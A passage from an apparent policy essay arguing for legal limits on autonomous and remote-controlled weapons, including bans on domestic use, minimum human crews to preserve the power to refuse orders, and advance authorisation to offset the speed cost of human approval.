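The ban on domestic use has a stronger foundation in existing law. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids American troops from acting as police, although the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. A ban would need to let a country use the weapons against invaders on its own soil, since Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory. It could do so by forbidding attacks on the country's own citizens rather than all use of the weapons inside its borders.

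A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow remote-controlled ones. It would not have applied in 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a robot that an officer was steering. If one pilot can run five drones, as in the Ukrainian bomber unit, a usurper with 1,000 loyal pilots could use 5,000 drones. To preserve the protection that comes from people being able to refuse orders, a law would have to set a minimum number of people needed to control a large force, as well as limit how much the machines decide for themselves.

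### What the limits would cost in speed

The main military objection to such limits is that they slow a force's response. If 100 drones attack a ship within a minute, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only 12. A navy that required this approval would lose ships to one that did not. Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in his January strategy.

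The example is a good argument against having a person approve every shot, but people can make the important decisions earlier. The officer could spend five seconds authorising the ship to shoot at anything that approaches it during the next hour. Courts and legislatures would have even less reason to interfere with individual shots. They could instead approve decisions that normally take hours or days, such as starting a war, sending an army into the capital or changing whose orders the machines obey.

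A few of these decisions might still be urgent, particularly if an enemy had killed the president and half the cabinet. A law could name successors in advance and let them defend the country at once, but require a second institution to approve an attack on another country. That requirement might give an enemy that attacked first some extra time, but a rule against using the machines on the country's own citizens would not slow its defences at all.
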